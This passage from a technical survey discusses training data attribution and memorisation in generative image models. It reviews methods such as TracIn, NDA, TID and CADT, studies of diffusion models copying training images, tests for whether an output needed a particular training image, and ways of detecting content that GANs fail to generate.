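where θ_c stands for the parameters at checkpoint c. The product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on xᵢ also lowers the loss on z.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the gradients for xᵢ and z are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so their dot product is 3. At the second, they are (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), so their dot product is −0.25. The total is 2.75, which makes xᵢ a proponent. The self-influence of xᵢ is the sum of the dot products of each of its gradients with itself, 5 + 1.25 = 6.25. Self-influence by this formula is never negative and depends only on the lengths of the sample's gradients.

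Kong and Chaudhuri adapted the formula to VAEs and called the result VAE-TracIn. Because a VAE's loss depends on a randomly drawn latent vector, they averaged the gradients over several draws. They also tried an older approximation that uses second derivatives of the loss, but found it inaccurate for VAEs.

### What VAE-TracIn found

Kong and Chaudhuri trained VAEs on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on each of CIFAR-10's ten classes separately. They first checked how often a training image was its own strongest proponent, using the first 128 images of each dataset. On MNIST, the share was 0.992 with 64 latent dimensions and 1.000 with 128. On the full CIFAR-10, it was only 0.609 and 0.602, but it averaged 0.998 for the models trained on a single class. They suggest that the full CIFAR-10 model had not learned its data well.

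A method that fails this check is suspect, but even ranking training images by pixel distance would get a perfect score, since every image is at distance zero from itself. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the samples that influenced the model.

The formula helps explain why samples with high self-influence tend to have high loss, since a sample that the model fits badly usually has a large gradient. To test data cleaning, Kong and Chaudhuri added 1,000 images from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, to the MNIST training set, and 1,000 celebrity photographs to CIFAR-10. They sorted all the training images by self-influence to see how early the added ones appeared. The area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is random and 1 is nearly perfect, was 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for CIFAR-10. These scores are good enough to help a person decide which images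 to inspect, but not to delete images automatically.

For each of 128 test digits, the researchers looked at the 0.1% of training images with the highest influence (the strongest proponents) and the 0.1% with the lowest (the strongest opponents), 60 images each. Between 82% and 84% of the proponents showed the same digit as the test image, as did 37% to 43% of the opponents. About 10% would be expected by chance. The opponents of a "two" were often other twos with a different thickness or style. This resembles the Gaussian mixture, where unusual members of a cluster can lower the likelihood of the others.

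The results on CIFAR-10 were less useful. Strong proponents matched the test image's colours, but were often brighter, and their latent vectors were unusually long, averaging 7.42 compared with 5.06 for all training images. Such images can be outliers that are very bright or high in contrast. They affect how the model treats many other images, so the same few may appear as proponents of quite different test images. A user would learn which training images have strong effects in general, but little about the image they asked about.

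Kong and Chaudhuri compared VAE-TracIn's scores with labels, distances and losses. These comparisons don't show whether the VAE would have handled a test digit worse without that digit's proponents, which only retraining could establish.

### Influential and representative samples can be opposites

In the four-zeros example, the most typical training image has the lowest self-influence. MMD-critic's first prototype is the item with the highest average similarity to the pool. If MMD-critic uses the same Gaussian kernel as the density estimator, that average is proportional to the estimated density. The item with the highest density always has the lowest self-influence, so the first prototype has the lowest self-influence. With the zero at 1 degree as the only prototype, the top criticism is the zero at 6 degrees, which has the highest self-influence.

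Leave-one-out influence measures how hard a sample is to replace. If we add a second zero at 6 degrees, the self-influence of each copy drops from 7.70 to 0.47, because the model still has the other copy when one is removed. Removing both would still raise the loss at 6 degrees by 8.17, so together the images are no less important to the model than before.

For the same reason, typical images with low scores may still contribute a lot as a group. Hundreds of ordinary upright zeros may determine how the zeros model draws an upright zero, even though each has almost no measurable influence. UCSD ML similarly explains that, in VAEs, images with low self-influence resemble many others, so the model does not need to memorise each one.

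The opposition does not hold for every model. In a density estimator based on the k nearest neighbours, the points with the highest self-influence are those in an isolated cluster of exactly k members, and a point on its own may not stand out. The opposition also does not extend to influence on other images, since the nearest proponents of a typical test digit usually look typical themselves. Still, the samples with the highest self-influence are a poor summary of a training set, and the prototypes are a poor place to start looking for odd or faulty training images.

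### Diffusion models: comparing patches without the model

Data attribution is the usual name for finding the training images that influenced a diffusion model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, NDA, that needs only the generated image and the training set, not the diffusion model.

It rests on a formula for the ideal denoiser. Given a finite training set, the best guess at the clean version of a noisy image is a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those closest to the noisy image. A model that followed this formula exactly could only reproduce its training data. A theory by Kamb and Ganguli explains how real networks produce new images by assuming that they work on small patches, so that different parts of an output can draw on different training images. NDA uses the patch weights from this theory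 as influence scores:

weight(u) ∝ exp( −‖x_patch − √ᾱ·u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ) )

Here x_patch is a patch of the noised generated image, u is a training patch, and ᾱ is the factor that sets the noise level. The weights of all training patches add up to 1. For each location in the generated image, NDA adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image. It then sums over locations and averages over five noise levels. It also compares patches at half resolution and combines the results, which lets it pick up larger structures. A user can see which parts of a training image matched which parts of the output.

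Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They drew 64 random halves of the training set, trained three models on each half and recorded the average loss on a given image. For each half, they added up the scores of its training images to predict how well those models would do. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded losses. Random scores would give about 0%. Randomness in training probably keeps even a perfect method below 100%.

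The table gives the LDS for generated images. CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. CLIP similarity compares whole images using features from a separate network. D-TRAK is a gradient method designed for diffusion models.

| Method | Uses the diffusion model | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Yes | 3.8% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
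| CLIP similarity | No | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| NDA | No | 15.9% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 18.8% | 11.1% | 16.8% |

TracIn, the basis of VAE-TracIn, does hardly better than chance on CIFAR-10. This is a reason to run retraining tests on VAEs too, though it doesn't prove that TracIn fails for them. Even D-TRAK's correlations are low. NDA and D-TRAK also scored higher on unseen real images than on generated ones, with NDA at 24.9% on CIFAR-2, so they are weaker on the images that explanations of generative models are usually about.

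In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked training images for each of 60 outputs, retrained the model and generated each output again from the same random seed. The median pixel distance from the original on CIFAR-2 was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP similarity. NDA did better than D-TRAK here but worse by LDS, so the best method depends partly on the test. Removing 1,000 images is also a large change when the training set has only 5,000.

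NDA would give the same explanation for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues accept this and argue that people also judge where an image came from by its resemblance to others, without knowing how it was made. That may be enough for someone who has no access to a company's model. But NDA can't show that a particular model relied on an image, for the same reason that prototypes chosen from a dataset alone can't explain a model trained on it.

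### Estimating how the output would change

Most gradient methods estimate how removing a training image would change the loss on an output. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object that the loss can change without the output changing much. They instead estimate the change in what the model does during generation. At each noise level, a diffusion model estimates the score s, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. Liu and colleagues define the influence of training image xᵢ on an output x̂ as

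τ(xᵢ; x̂) = average over noise of ‖ s(x̂ + noise) − s₋ᵢ(x̂ + noise) ‖²

where s₋ᵢ is the score learned by a model trained without xᵢ. Because the difference is squared, this measure has no proponents or opponents. It shows only how much an image matters.

Their method, TID, estimates this quantity without retraining. It adds the same noise to the training image and the generated one, computes the gradient of the model's summed output for each, and compares the two gradients, giving less weight to directions in which gradients vary a lot across the training set. It also rescales the gradients so that images with large gradients do not dominate, as they can in TracIn.

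TID is slow because it must process the training images again for new outputs, so Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to imitate its rankings. TIDE turns the diffusion model's internal activations for an image into a list of 768 numbers, and it treats images with similar lists as influential on each other. TIDE takes milliseconds per output, which is less time than generating the image.

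To test each method, the researchers generated 20 images and used the method to select the top 2% of training images for each one. They removed all the selected images together, retrained the model from scratch and generated the 20 images again from the same starting noise. Four similarity measures compared the new versions with the originals. The AUROC measures how well these similarities distinguish a method's removals from random removals, and a score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal. The table gives averages over the four measures and six runs for CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (paintings) and MS-COCO (captioned photographs). MUCS, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, adjusts the model to unlearn an output and then checks which training images the model handles differently.

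| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Removing TID's selections lowered the similarity to the original outputs by 16% to 19% on average, compared with 2% to 3% for random removal. The random control removed about a third of the data and TID slightly less, so TID's larger effect did not come from removing more images. Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret because the methods removed different amounts of data, and AUROC rises with the amount removed. On ArtBench-10, CLIP's selections overlapped so much that they covered only 21% of the data, while TIDE's covered 30%. On CIFAR-10, TIDE's AUROC rose from 0.784 when it selected 1% per output to 0.938 when it selected 5%.

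These results are good evidence that the methods find groups of images that matter. They provide little evidence about any single image, because about 30% of the training set was removed at once. Whether single training images explain an output at all is a separate question.

A plausible-looking explanation still needs testing. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method ranked skateboarding scenes highest, even the methods that did poorly in the retraining test. Liu and colleagues conclude that such agreement is not evidence of faithful attribution. They also warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

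### Attributing one feature of an image

Some training images can influence an output's subject while others influence its style. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CADT, a method that ranks training images separately for each such feature.

Suppose the output is a watercolour dog and the feature is its style. CADT adds noise to the image and runs the model on it twice, once with the original label and once with "watercolour" replaced by a reference style. The noisy image is the same both times, so the difference between the model's internal activations should reflect the style alone. CADT repeats this at successive noise levels and records the strength of the difference and the direction in which it changes. This record is called a response trajectory. CADT does the same for every training image, then ranks the images by how closely their trajectories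 match the output's.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then examined red triangles, which were not in the training data. When the feature was shape, 92% of CADT's top ten training images had the right shape, and when it was colour, 94% had the right colour. D-TRAK gives a single ranking for the whole image, and only 1% of its top ten had the right shape, although nearly all had the right colour. CADT's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where 21.7% of its top five had the right class, compared with 18.5% for D-TRAK.

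However, these figures measure whether the retrieved images share a feature with the output, not whether they influenced it. Sorting the training images by label could give a perfect score without using the model. The method's "counterfactual" changes a label, whereas leave-one-out influence requires changing the training set. Zhang and colleagues state that their scores are not equivalent to removing an image and retraining.

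They decided against LDS partly because a random half of the training set usually still contains enough examples of a common feature for the model to learn it. The same redundancy gives typical images low self-influence. This is a fair objection to testing with random halves, but one could still remove the top-ranked images as a group, as Liu and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small retraining study with two styles of painting. Removing all the paintings in one style raised the denoising error on that style, relative to the other style, more than removing the same number of paintings at random. This shows that the training data for a style matter, but it doesn't test CADT's ranking. When they removed CADT's top-ranked images instead, the retrained models changed more than after random removal. They measured this change in the models' training and parameters, but didn't test whether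 a given output lost the feature that CADT had attributed to those images.

### Objections to influence estimates in large networks

One objection concerns the mathematics. A common estimate of influence, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning, is

influence(xᵢ, z) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

up to a constant factor. H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. H⁻¹∇ℓ(xᵢ) estimates how the best parameters would shift if xᵢ counted slightly less in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that this requires training to have reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Large networks rarely meet that condition, and the usual repairs change what the formula estimates.

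*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling parameter settings near those of the trained model. The method matches the best classical estimates and scales to models with billions of parameters. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend influence functions theoretically, showing that they also arise as a limiting case of tracking a sample's effect through training, without assuming that the loss is convex.

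Mlodozeniec and colleagues also address randomness in training. Two training runs on the same data give different models, so the difference between a model trained with an image and one trained without it may be mostly chance. They propose estimating how an image changes the whole distribution of results over many runs. Some images change that distribution a lot without changing its average, and a method that measures only the average would miss them.

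*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) also notes that adding noise to the training data or removing a few examples can significantly change influence rankings. It derives limits on how much an influence estimate can shift under such changes, but finds that a simple extension of the approach to deep networks fails badly. A user can at least check whether the top proponents stay the same for a second model trained on slightly different data.

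Different methods also often give different rankings for the same model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the methods may be estimating different things, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that most are inaccurate. They used a classifier of clothing pictures simple enough to calculate the effects accurately. Ranking images by the effect of removing them gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The effect of one training step on an image was almost uncorrelated with the effect of slightly reweighting it and training to the new optimum.

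That result matters for TracIn because TracIn adds up the effects of single training steps, while leave-one-out influence compares fully trained models. Kong and Chaudhuri expected TracIn and the Hessian formula to agree under ideal conditions. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that they might not, although it started from a fully trained model and TracIn uses checkpoints from throughout training. The quantity measured matters in diffusion models too. When Liu and colleagues made TID use the denoising loss instead of the model's output, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.757. But if two methods estimate the same quantity and still disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

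Another worry is that influence scores mostly pick up superficial similarity. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and a second without any sentence that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, such as the use of "himself" or Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. In earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

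*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defends the scores by citing evidence that they reflect shared internal mechanisms. In a model trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, for example, influence followed which of the model's internal circuits each sample relied on. Both findings can be true, since a sentence may help a model learn a pattern without containing it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a supporting study by Dai and colleagues, which used a filter to find direct examples of certain grammatical patterns, then removed the most influential of the sentences the filter had not matched. This reduced the models' accuracy on the patterns more than removing the same number of random sentences did.

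## When an output looks like a training sample

A much simpler way to look for the source of an output is to search the training set for the most similar image and print the two side by side. Goodfellow and colleagues printed such pairs to show that their GAN had not memorised its data. But when the two images look alike, readers tend to conclude that the model made the output from that training image.

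An output may resemble a training image for any of three reasons. The model may have memorised the image and copied it. It may have combined parts found in many training images into a result that happens to resemble one of them. Or it may have learned what such images have in common, so that it would have produced the same output without that image in the training set. A reader can identify a source from the two images alone only if the output is a copy.

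### Copies

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that large image generators can reproduce training images almost exactly. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training set and generated 500 images from each. Different random noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, and compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies by pixel distance and 109 in all when they also judged by eye. In 58% of them, the main subject was a recognisable person.

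Google's Imagen copied training images more often than Stable Diffusion, with the same procedure finding 23 copies from only 1,000 captions. Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. These figures don't measure how often the models copy in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts to find copies.

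There is little comparable evidence for newer released models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.0 on 500 prompts known to trigger copying in earlier versions. Only 39 gave outputs above 0.3 on SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images. But a new model may have memorised different images, which these prompts would not reveal. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that many prompts known to trigger copying also give new pictures, so one original-looking output does not rule out copying in other outputs from the same prompt.

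Researchers can count copies more thoroughly in models they train themselves. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) trained diffusion models with about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. By the end of training, 1% of outputs were copies with the largest set and 100% with the smaller ones. Copying began after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the size of the set. When they stopped training on the largest set at that point, they found no copies.

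In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that a model tended to memorise typical training images before the oddest ones, even though the oddest have the highest self-influence. They trained the model on 10,000 celebrity photographs until 29.2% of its outputs were copies, and estimated how common each photograph was from labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". On average, photographs with common combinations of features were copied earlier in training. The same was true with 1,000 photographs, where copies reached 98% of outputs. Rare images can also be copied, as Imagen's three unusual images show. But if common-looking images are often copied first, early copies will be hard to recognise, because a common-looking face resembles many training images anyway.

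### How close a match must be

An output can be very close to a training image without being a copy of it. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from models trained on CIFAR-10 and first flagged every output within a fixed, very small pixel distance of a training image. Nearly all of these were plain blue skies or green landscapes, and any two pictures of a clear sky are close in pixel distance even if neither is a copy of the other.

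They therefore asked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with other training images, using the ratio

d(output, nearest image) / (0.5 × average d to the 50 nearest images)

A low ratio indicates a copy. In one example, a new picture of a sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. If the distances to the 50 nearest training images averaged 0.07 for the sky and 0.2 for the copy, the ratios would be 1.7 and 0.7. With this test, the researchers found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

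Favero and colleagues used a simpler version, which counts an output as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. If the training set contains the same image twice, a copy of that image is equally close to both, so the test misses it. Models copy duplicated images most readily, so the test is reliable only if the training set has no near-duplicates.

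Repetition is also an imperfect sign of copying. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) searched for near-duplicates of each output among the training images and the model's other outputs. Some outputs recurred but had no match in the training set. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. Such outputs were most common at training-set sizes where models were moving from copying to producing new images. Someone without access to the training set could easily mistake them for copies.

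### Mosaics of small patches

The patch theory that Zhao and colleagues used for attribution comes from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025). The theory starts from the ideal denoiser, which can only reproduce training images. If a half-denoised picture is slightly closer to one training image than to the rest, this denoiser pulls it towards that image, and the pull strengthens as the match improves, until the picture is a copy. Real networks can produce new images only because they don't match the ideal denoiser exactly.

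Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The first is locality, where each pixel's update depends only on nearby pixels. The second is translation equivariance, where shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They derived the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. With equivariance alone, it can only produce shifted copies of whole training images. With locality alone, different regions can follow different training images, but each patch stays in its original position. With both, any training patch can appear anywhere, as long as it fits its surroundings.

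The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a network that processes 3 × 3 pixels at a time. The network can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 neighbourhood centred on it. These patterns include stripes two pixels wide, which appear in neither training image. A black pixel in such a stripe has six black pixels in its neighbourhood, including itself, and three white ones.

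The theory gives a formula that predicts the image a trained network will generate from the same starting noise, once the patch size at each noise level is fitted to that network. For purely convolutional networks on four datasets, the median r² between the predicted and actual images ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image is generated without information about distant parts, and the number of legs can come out wrong.

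Many image generators use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's predictions matched the network's outputs with a median r² of about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that copies whole images. The network often produced a recognisable object where the theory gave a less coherent mosaic with a similar layout. So patches explain much of this network's output, but not how it forms coherent objects. The theory's success also doesn't mean that a network stores a library of patches and looks them up.

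If an output is a mosaic, its nearest training image may have contributed very little to it. Thousands of training images may also contain nearly the same five-pixel-wide patch, so even a perfect match for one patch would hardly identify a source.

Shared parts are weak evidence of memorisation for another reason. A model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would still produce many parts that occur in its training set. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this in experiments on artificial strings, which they built from known rules so that they could count every valid part. Their measure is

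λ = (N_c − N_g f) / (N_g (1 − f))

where N_g is the number of valid parts the model generated, N_c is how many of them occur in the training set, and f is the fraction of all valid parts that the training set contains. Suppose a model generates 1,000 valid parts, 400 of them occur in the training set, and the training set contains a quarter of all valid parts. Fair sampling would give 250 matches, so λ = 150/750 = 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of the time and otherwise sampled fairly. In the experiments, λ rose for small parts before the models reproduced any complete training string. Nobody can list every valid part of a photograph, so this correction isn't available for most real images.

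### Models with no training images in common

A direct way to test whether an output depends on particular training images is to train a second model on different ones. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues did this with celebrity faces in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They removed duplicates, trained two denoisers on non-overlapping sets, and generated an image from each using the same starting noise.

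| Images in each set | Outputs of the two models |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Near-copies of each model's own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical to each other, and no longer like the images in either training set |

With 100,000 training images each, the two models learned almost the same distribution from different data. This result is compatible with the patch theory, because two sets that large probably contain close matches for almost every small patch.

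The amount of training matters as well as the number of images. Favero and colleagues trained two models on 2,048 faces each, again with no overlap, and compared their outputs throughout training. At first the two models generated nearly identical faces from the same noise. Once memorisation began, their outputs diverged and each model's faces became more like its own training images. So if training stops early enough, a model's outputs can barely depend on which images it was trained on, even when the training set is fairly small.

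Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the safe period may be shorter than it looks. They trained 15 models on sets of 1,024 small greyscale images of faces and compared the outputs of models trained on different sets. The outputs were most alike early in training, then became less similar while the error on unseen faces was still falling. Near the lowest error, where many people would stop training, some outputs shared features with their nearest training images. Yet the one-third test classed fewer than one in 1,000 outputs as copies on average. Random differences between training runs could explain some of the divergence, but they alone would not explain why the models' disagreement also came to depend on whether a test image was from one of their training sets.

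Even the agreement at 100,000 images is incomplete. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment and obtained similar results with two other training objectives. They then added very small amounts of noise to clean images and compared the directions in which two models would move the noisy images. At the lowest noise level, the cosine similarity of these directions was only 0.55, where 1 means the same direction. The models had learned a similar overall appearance for faces, but much less similar finest details.

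### Structural memorisation

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, use the term structural memorisation for a consistent difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it ever outputs a copy. They add the same amount of noise to both kinds of image, let the model remove it, and compare the errors:

gap = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

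An error of 0.12 on unseen images and 0.10 on training images gives a gap of 0.2. In models of ImageNet and CIFAR, the gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels. Any image is easy to restore when there is almost no noise, and when there is a lot, the best guess is close to an average of the training images.

This gap concerns noised versions of real images, so Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the generation process. At each stage, they measured the average similarity of the model's current estimate of the finished picture to the 20 nearest training images and to the 20 nearest unseen images of the same class. With more training, the estimates became more similar to both, but the difference in favor of the training images grew. A model can therefore produce more realistic pictures while relying more on its training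 images. Kaiser and Kollmann acknowledge that how this reliance relates to copying in the finished pictures is still an open question.

### Was the training image needed?

The experiments with separate training sets support an argument against reading a source into a likeness:

1. Model A trained on an image x and produced an output that looks like x.
2. Model B, which never trained on x, produces practically the same output from the same noise.
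3. If a model can produce an output without training on x, then x is not necessary for that output.
4. So the likeness does not show that A needed x.

The second premise is false for the models trained on 100 faces and approximately true for those trained on 100,000. It also requires that B's training set contained no near-duplicate of x. The face experiments may not meet this condition, because the celebrity collection contains many photographs of each person, so two sets without a shared photograph may still share people.

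The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because x may have helped to shape model A even if other images would have had the same effect. Similarly, if a baker uses one mill's flour when another's would have given the same loaf, the first mill's flour wasn't necessary, but it still went into the loaf.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, tested whether an output depended on a particular training image without training a new model for each image they tested. They trained groups of diffusion models, usually 22 per group, that generate images together by averaging their noise predictions. About half the models in a group trained on any given image, and that half was different for every image. To remove an image's influence, they switched off every model that had trained on it and generated the output again from the same noise.

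With 256 handwritten digits in the training set, the images whose removal changed an output most tended to look like that output. With 8,192 digits, some outputs had very close matches in the training set, but removing the match did not visibly change the output. The largest change that any single removal could cause also shrank as training sets grew. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, Dai and Gifford divided the training set into 190 groups of about 316 images. For 14 of 3,731 outputs, removing any one group left every pixel unchanged.

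To check the method, they also retrained a model 384 times, leaving out a different image each time. For each of 1,024 outputs, they compared the eight most similar training images with the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two sets overlapped for only 283 outputs, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Similarity was therefore a better guide than guessing, but for most outputs it found none of the eight images whose removal mattered most.

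However, influence can be spread over many interchangeable images, like the hundreds of upright zeros that may matter as a group but not individually. *MMDT* (2025) reports, for example, that six open-source image generators tend to reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark. The models probably did not need any particular photograph to learn the mark, but they could hardly have learned it without any watermarked photographs. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they did not test removing combinations of sources.

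This reply is right about groups of training images, as Liu and colleagues' retraining tests showed, but it doesn't justify the inference from a single pair. Even as a group, the images that look most like the output are not always the ones that matter. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the output was a car, and the model still drew a car after they removed the training images with the highest CLIP similarity to that output and retrained. When they instead removed the images chosen by an influence method, the retrained model drew something between a car and a horse. The experiments with separate training sets don't contradict the reply either. They show that the model didn't need any particular collection of faces, but because they replace one large collection with another, they don't show that it could have done without faces.

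### What a nearest-neighbour display can establish

A nearest-neighbour display can give strong evidence of copying when the match is nearly exact and far closer than the best matches from other originals. The evidence is stronger if the shared details are arbitrary, such as the folds in a curtain, because two independent pictures would almost never share them. If the training set contains several copies of the original, the display cannot show which copy the model learned from, but that rarely matters to someone who only wants to know whether the picture is new.

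If a search finds no close match, the output is probably not a copy of a whole training image, provided that the search covered the full training set and allowed for changes such as cropping and mirroring. The output could still contain a copied foreground or background, or reveal something else specific about the training data. For example, Stable Diffusion produced an easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama that was far from every training image by pixel distance, so Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorised.

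Showing the nearest image from a set the model never trained on would also help. This set should be the same size as the training set, since a larger one will contain closer matches by chance. If the unseen image is usually just as close to the output as the training image, the likeness is no evidence of copying. If the training images are consistently closer across many randomly chosen outputs, the outputs depend on the particular images in the training set, even if no single pair looks like a copy.

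## What a set of examples leaves out: missing content and rare behaviour

No number of outputs can prove that a model is unable to produce something else. Suppose none of the zeros model's first 200 outputs has a gap at the top. The model may be unable to draw such a zero, or it may draw one in every 5,000 outputs. Finding missing content requires something to compare the outputs with, usually the training data. Finding rare behaviour requires either a great many outputs or a way to estimate the behaviour's probability before it has appeared.

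### Why outputs can look good while content is missing

Researchers call it mode dropping when a model fails to generate some kinds of content that were in its training data. (A "mode" here is a kind of content, not the single most probable output.) Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, describe a model's performance by its precision, meaning how plausible its outputs are, and its recall, meaning how much of the data's variety they cover. People can judge precision from a page of outputs, but they can't judge recall because they can't remember the training set well enough to notice what is missing.

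The training objective affects how easily a model can drop content. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model that gives a training example almost no probability, because the likelihood is a product over all the examples. GAN training has no such penalty. In theory, a common version comes close to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages the model's departure from the data over the model's own outputs.

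For example, suppose 99% of the training zeros are closed and 1% have a gap. If a model draws only closed zeros, its reverse KL divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The forward KL divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises, is infinite. Li and Malik warn that the theory assumes access to the true data distribution during training, not a finite sample, so it is only a rough guide to real GANs.

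Maximum likelihood does not guarantee the right proportions either. If the model draws open zeros 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the forward divergence is only 0.014, but a page of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no open zeros, compared with 13% for a perfect model.

### Objects that vanish from generated scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for missing content by measuring how much of each type of object appeared in the images. For GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms or churches, they ran 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. The church model produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. One bedroom model, WGAN-GP, produced too few pixels of beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, a better model, matched the real photographs on those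 three classes but still produced too few pixels of doors, wardrobes and people.

To summarise the differences, they applied the FID formula to the pixel counts instead of Inception features. The distance from real bedrooms was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, while two samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart. Unlike with FID, one can see which objects account for the distance.

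The counts alone don't show whether a generator leaves people out or draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest image the generator could make. But a search over latent vectors tends to get stuck when the generator is large.

They got around this by searching over the input to the generator's later layers. The early layers turn the latent vector into a block of numbers r, and the later layers turn r into an image. Every image the generator can make comes from some r, so if no r gives an image with the person in it, no latent vector does either. This easier search was more than 99% accurate on images that the generator itself had made.

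Large human figures and the parallel lines of fences disappeared from the reconstructions of real photographs. The generator produced scenes that looked as if they had never been there, rather than blurring or distorting them, so nobody could tell from a page of its outputs that anything was missing. Rarity in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because people were more common in the church photographs than fountains, which the model did not leave out in the same way.

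A failed reconstruction is evidence that the generator can't produce an image, but a good one doesn't prove that it ever would, because the later layers can make images that the whole generator can't. The search could fail on a photograph even though it works on generated images, but its high accuracy makes this an unlikely explanation for such consistent omissions.

### Recall scores that barely notice

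Standard recall scores provide an automatic check for missing content. Each score is the share of real items that lie inside the estimated support of the model's distribution, which is the region where its outputs can fall.

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) tested these scores in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* by gradually replacing other generated digits with zeros. They started with 1,000 images of each MNIST digit from a GAN, deleted each image of the digits one to nine with the same probability, and replaced the deleted images with new zeros. As they raised the probability, FID rose, but standard precision and recall did not change until no images of one to nine were left.

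When the probability is 0.9, the set contains about 9,100 zeros and 100 of each other digit. Sevens still count as covered under standard recall, because 100 sevens reach the same region as 1,000. In this case, a person looking at 20 random outputs would notice the imbalance that the score doesn't reflect, because about 18 of them would be zeros.

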